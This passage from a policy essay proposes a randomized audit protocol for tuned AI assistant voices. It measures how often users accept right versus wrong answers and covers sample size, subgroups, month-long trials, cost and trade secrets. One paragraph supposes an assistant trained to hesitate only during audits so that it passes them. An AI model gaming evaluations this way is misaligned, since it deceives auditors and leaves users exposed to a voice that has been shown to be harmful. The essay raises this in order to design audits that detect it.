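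The limit of two also depends on the assistant's accuracy. Suppose users accept the same percentages of right and wrong answers as before. If the assistant is right 95 times in 100, voice B leads users to accept 19 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones, and the limit rises to 9.5. If it is right only 60 times in 100, they accept 12 more right answers and 16 more wrong ones, and the limit falls to 0.75. The same voice could therefore help users with questions the assistant usually gets right, such as how long to boil an egg, and harm them with questions it often gets wrong, such as when their bus leaves.

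The gap alone isn't enough either. A third voice might raise acceptance of right answers to 90% and of wrong ones to 60%. The gap would stay at 30 points, but users would accept 4 more wrong answers than with voice A. An audit should report both the gap and how harmful accepting a wrong answer must be before the new voice stops being worthwhile.

### From the example to a test protocol

Zhang and colleagues already tested voices with planted false information. A regulator could require a larger and more careful version before a company releases a tuned voice:

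1. The company registers the new voice, a comparison voice, the user groups and the pass mark before the test begins.
2. An independent auditor draws up the questions and keeps them secret. The wrong answers come from mistakes the assistant has really made, because nobody learns much from errors that everyone notices.
3. Software assigns consenting participants to the voices at random. Everyone hears the same words.
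4. Participants accept each answer, reject it or spend time checking it. They earn a small bonus for good decisions, so mistakes cost them something.
5. The auditor corrects every planted error at the end.

For assistants that sell things, the questions should include offers as well as facts. Half of the offers could be good for the customer and half worse than an available alternative, such as a kettle offered without mentioning an equally good one that is cheaper. The auditor would then compare how often people accept each kind.

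The test would have to warn participants that some answers are wrong, which would probably make them more careful than usual, so it could underestimate how many mistakes people accept in everyday life. This should affect the comparison between voices less, because every participant gets the same warning.

**The pass mark.** A lack of significant difference between the voices shouldn't count as a pass, since a company could get that result by testing very few people. Instead, the company should have to show that the new voice doesn't narrow the gap by more than, say, 5 points, even after allowing for the margin of error. If individuals' gaps have a standard deviation of 26 points (another invented figure), the number of people needed for each voice is

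n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (26 / 5)² ≈ 424

With that many people, a voice that had no effect on the gap would pass about 80% of the time. The auditor would also have to decide in advance how harmful a wrong answer is in each subject, rating medicine far above music.

A voice that passes on average can still fail for some groups of users. Suppose 80% of answers are right, and voice B raises older users' acceptance of right answers from 85% to 90% and of wrong answers from 40% to 90%. For every 100 questions, they accept 4 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones, so voice B is worse for them unless the harm from accepting a wrong answer is less than 0.4 times the benefit of accepting a right one. The auditor should test older people, teenagers, people with hearing loss and very heavy users separately, with enough people in each group for reliable results.

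One session can't show what happens once people know the assistant, so participants should use it for at least a month, learning about its mistakes only as they would in ordinary life. Halfway through, the auditor could secretly raise the error rate from 20 to 40 in every 100 answers. If people with the comparison voice begin to accept fewer answers and people with the tuned voice don't, the tuned voice is sustaining trust that the assistant no longer deserves.

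Adaptive voices need this longer test most, because the software takes time to learn what works on each person. The test should compare people whose assistant's voice adapts to them with people whose assistant's voice stays the same.

When a model composes and speaks in one step, tuning its voice could also change its answers, and a test using identical words would not detect that. The auditor would therefore also run live conversations, check each answer's accuracy afterwards and compare the gaps again.

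Companies would still try to pass the audit with a bad voice. A developer might train its assistant to hesitate on the kinds of questions auditors ask. This would help users if the assistant learned to hesitate whenever it was likely to be wrong, but not if it learned to hesitate only during tests. Auditors would have to keep changing the questions and occasionally retest voices already in use.

### Cost, trade secrets and accessibility

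Testing two voices in five user groups would take about 4,240 people. Paying each person $100 for a month, as the MIT and OpenAI trial did, would cost about $424,000, plus the cost of staff and of replacing dropouts. A company with millions of users can afford this, but a startup may not be able to.

Regulators could set a size threshold for testing, as China does for some of its safety assessments. Firms that sell ready-made voices could test each one once, so small developers who use it unchanged don't have to repeat the test. A developer that chooses a different voice for each caller would still have to test its method of choosing. A full audit of every small change would be excessive, so a company might run a short test for an update and the month-long test for a new voice or a new way of adapting the voice.

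Companies may also object that audits would expose trade secrets, such as their training data and the way they score voices. The auditor needs neither to run the test, only to play the voice and record people's decisions. The public could see the acceptance rates without learning the settings that produced them, which would also keep scammers from copying those settings. Trade secrets would be harder to protect under a ban on certain targets, since inspectors would have to read the company's experiment records. The inspectors could keep those records confidential, but outsiders would then have to trust them.

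The most serious objection to a strict ban is about accessibility. A voice that older people can follow more easily will probably raise acceptance simply because they understand more answers. A developer who isn't allowed to select for acceptance might hesitate to choose that voice, or to keep records showing that it helped.

An audit can distinguish a voice that helps users tell right answers from wrong ones from a voice that is only persuasive, by measuring how often users accept each kind of answer. If clearer speech raises acceptance of right answers from 70% to 85% and leaves acceptance of wrong answers at 40%, the gap between them grows from 30 points to 45. The audit should report results for people with hearing loss separately, because a voice that makes no difference to most users may help them a great deal. Controls that users set, such as speed and volume, should not need an audit.
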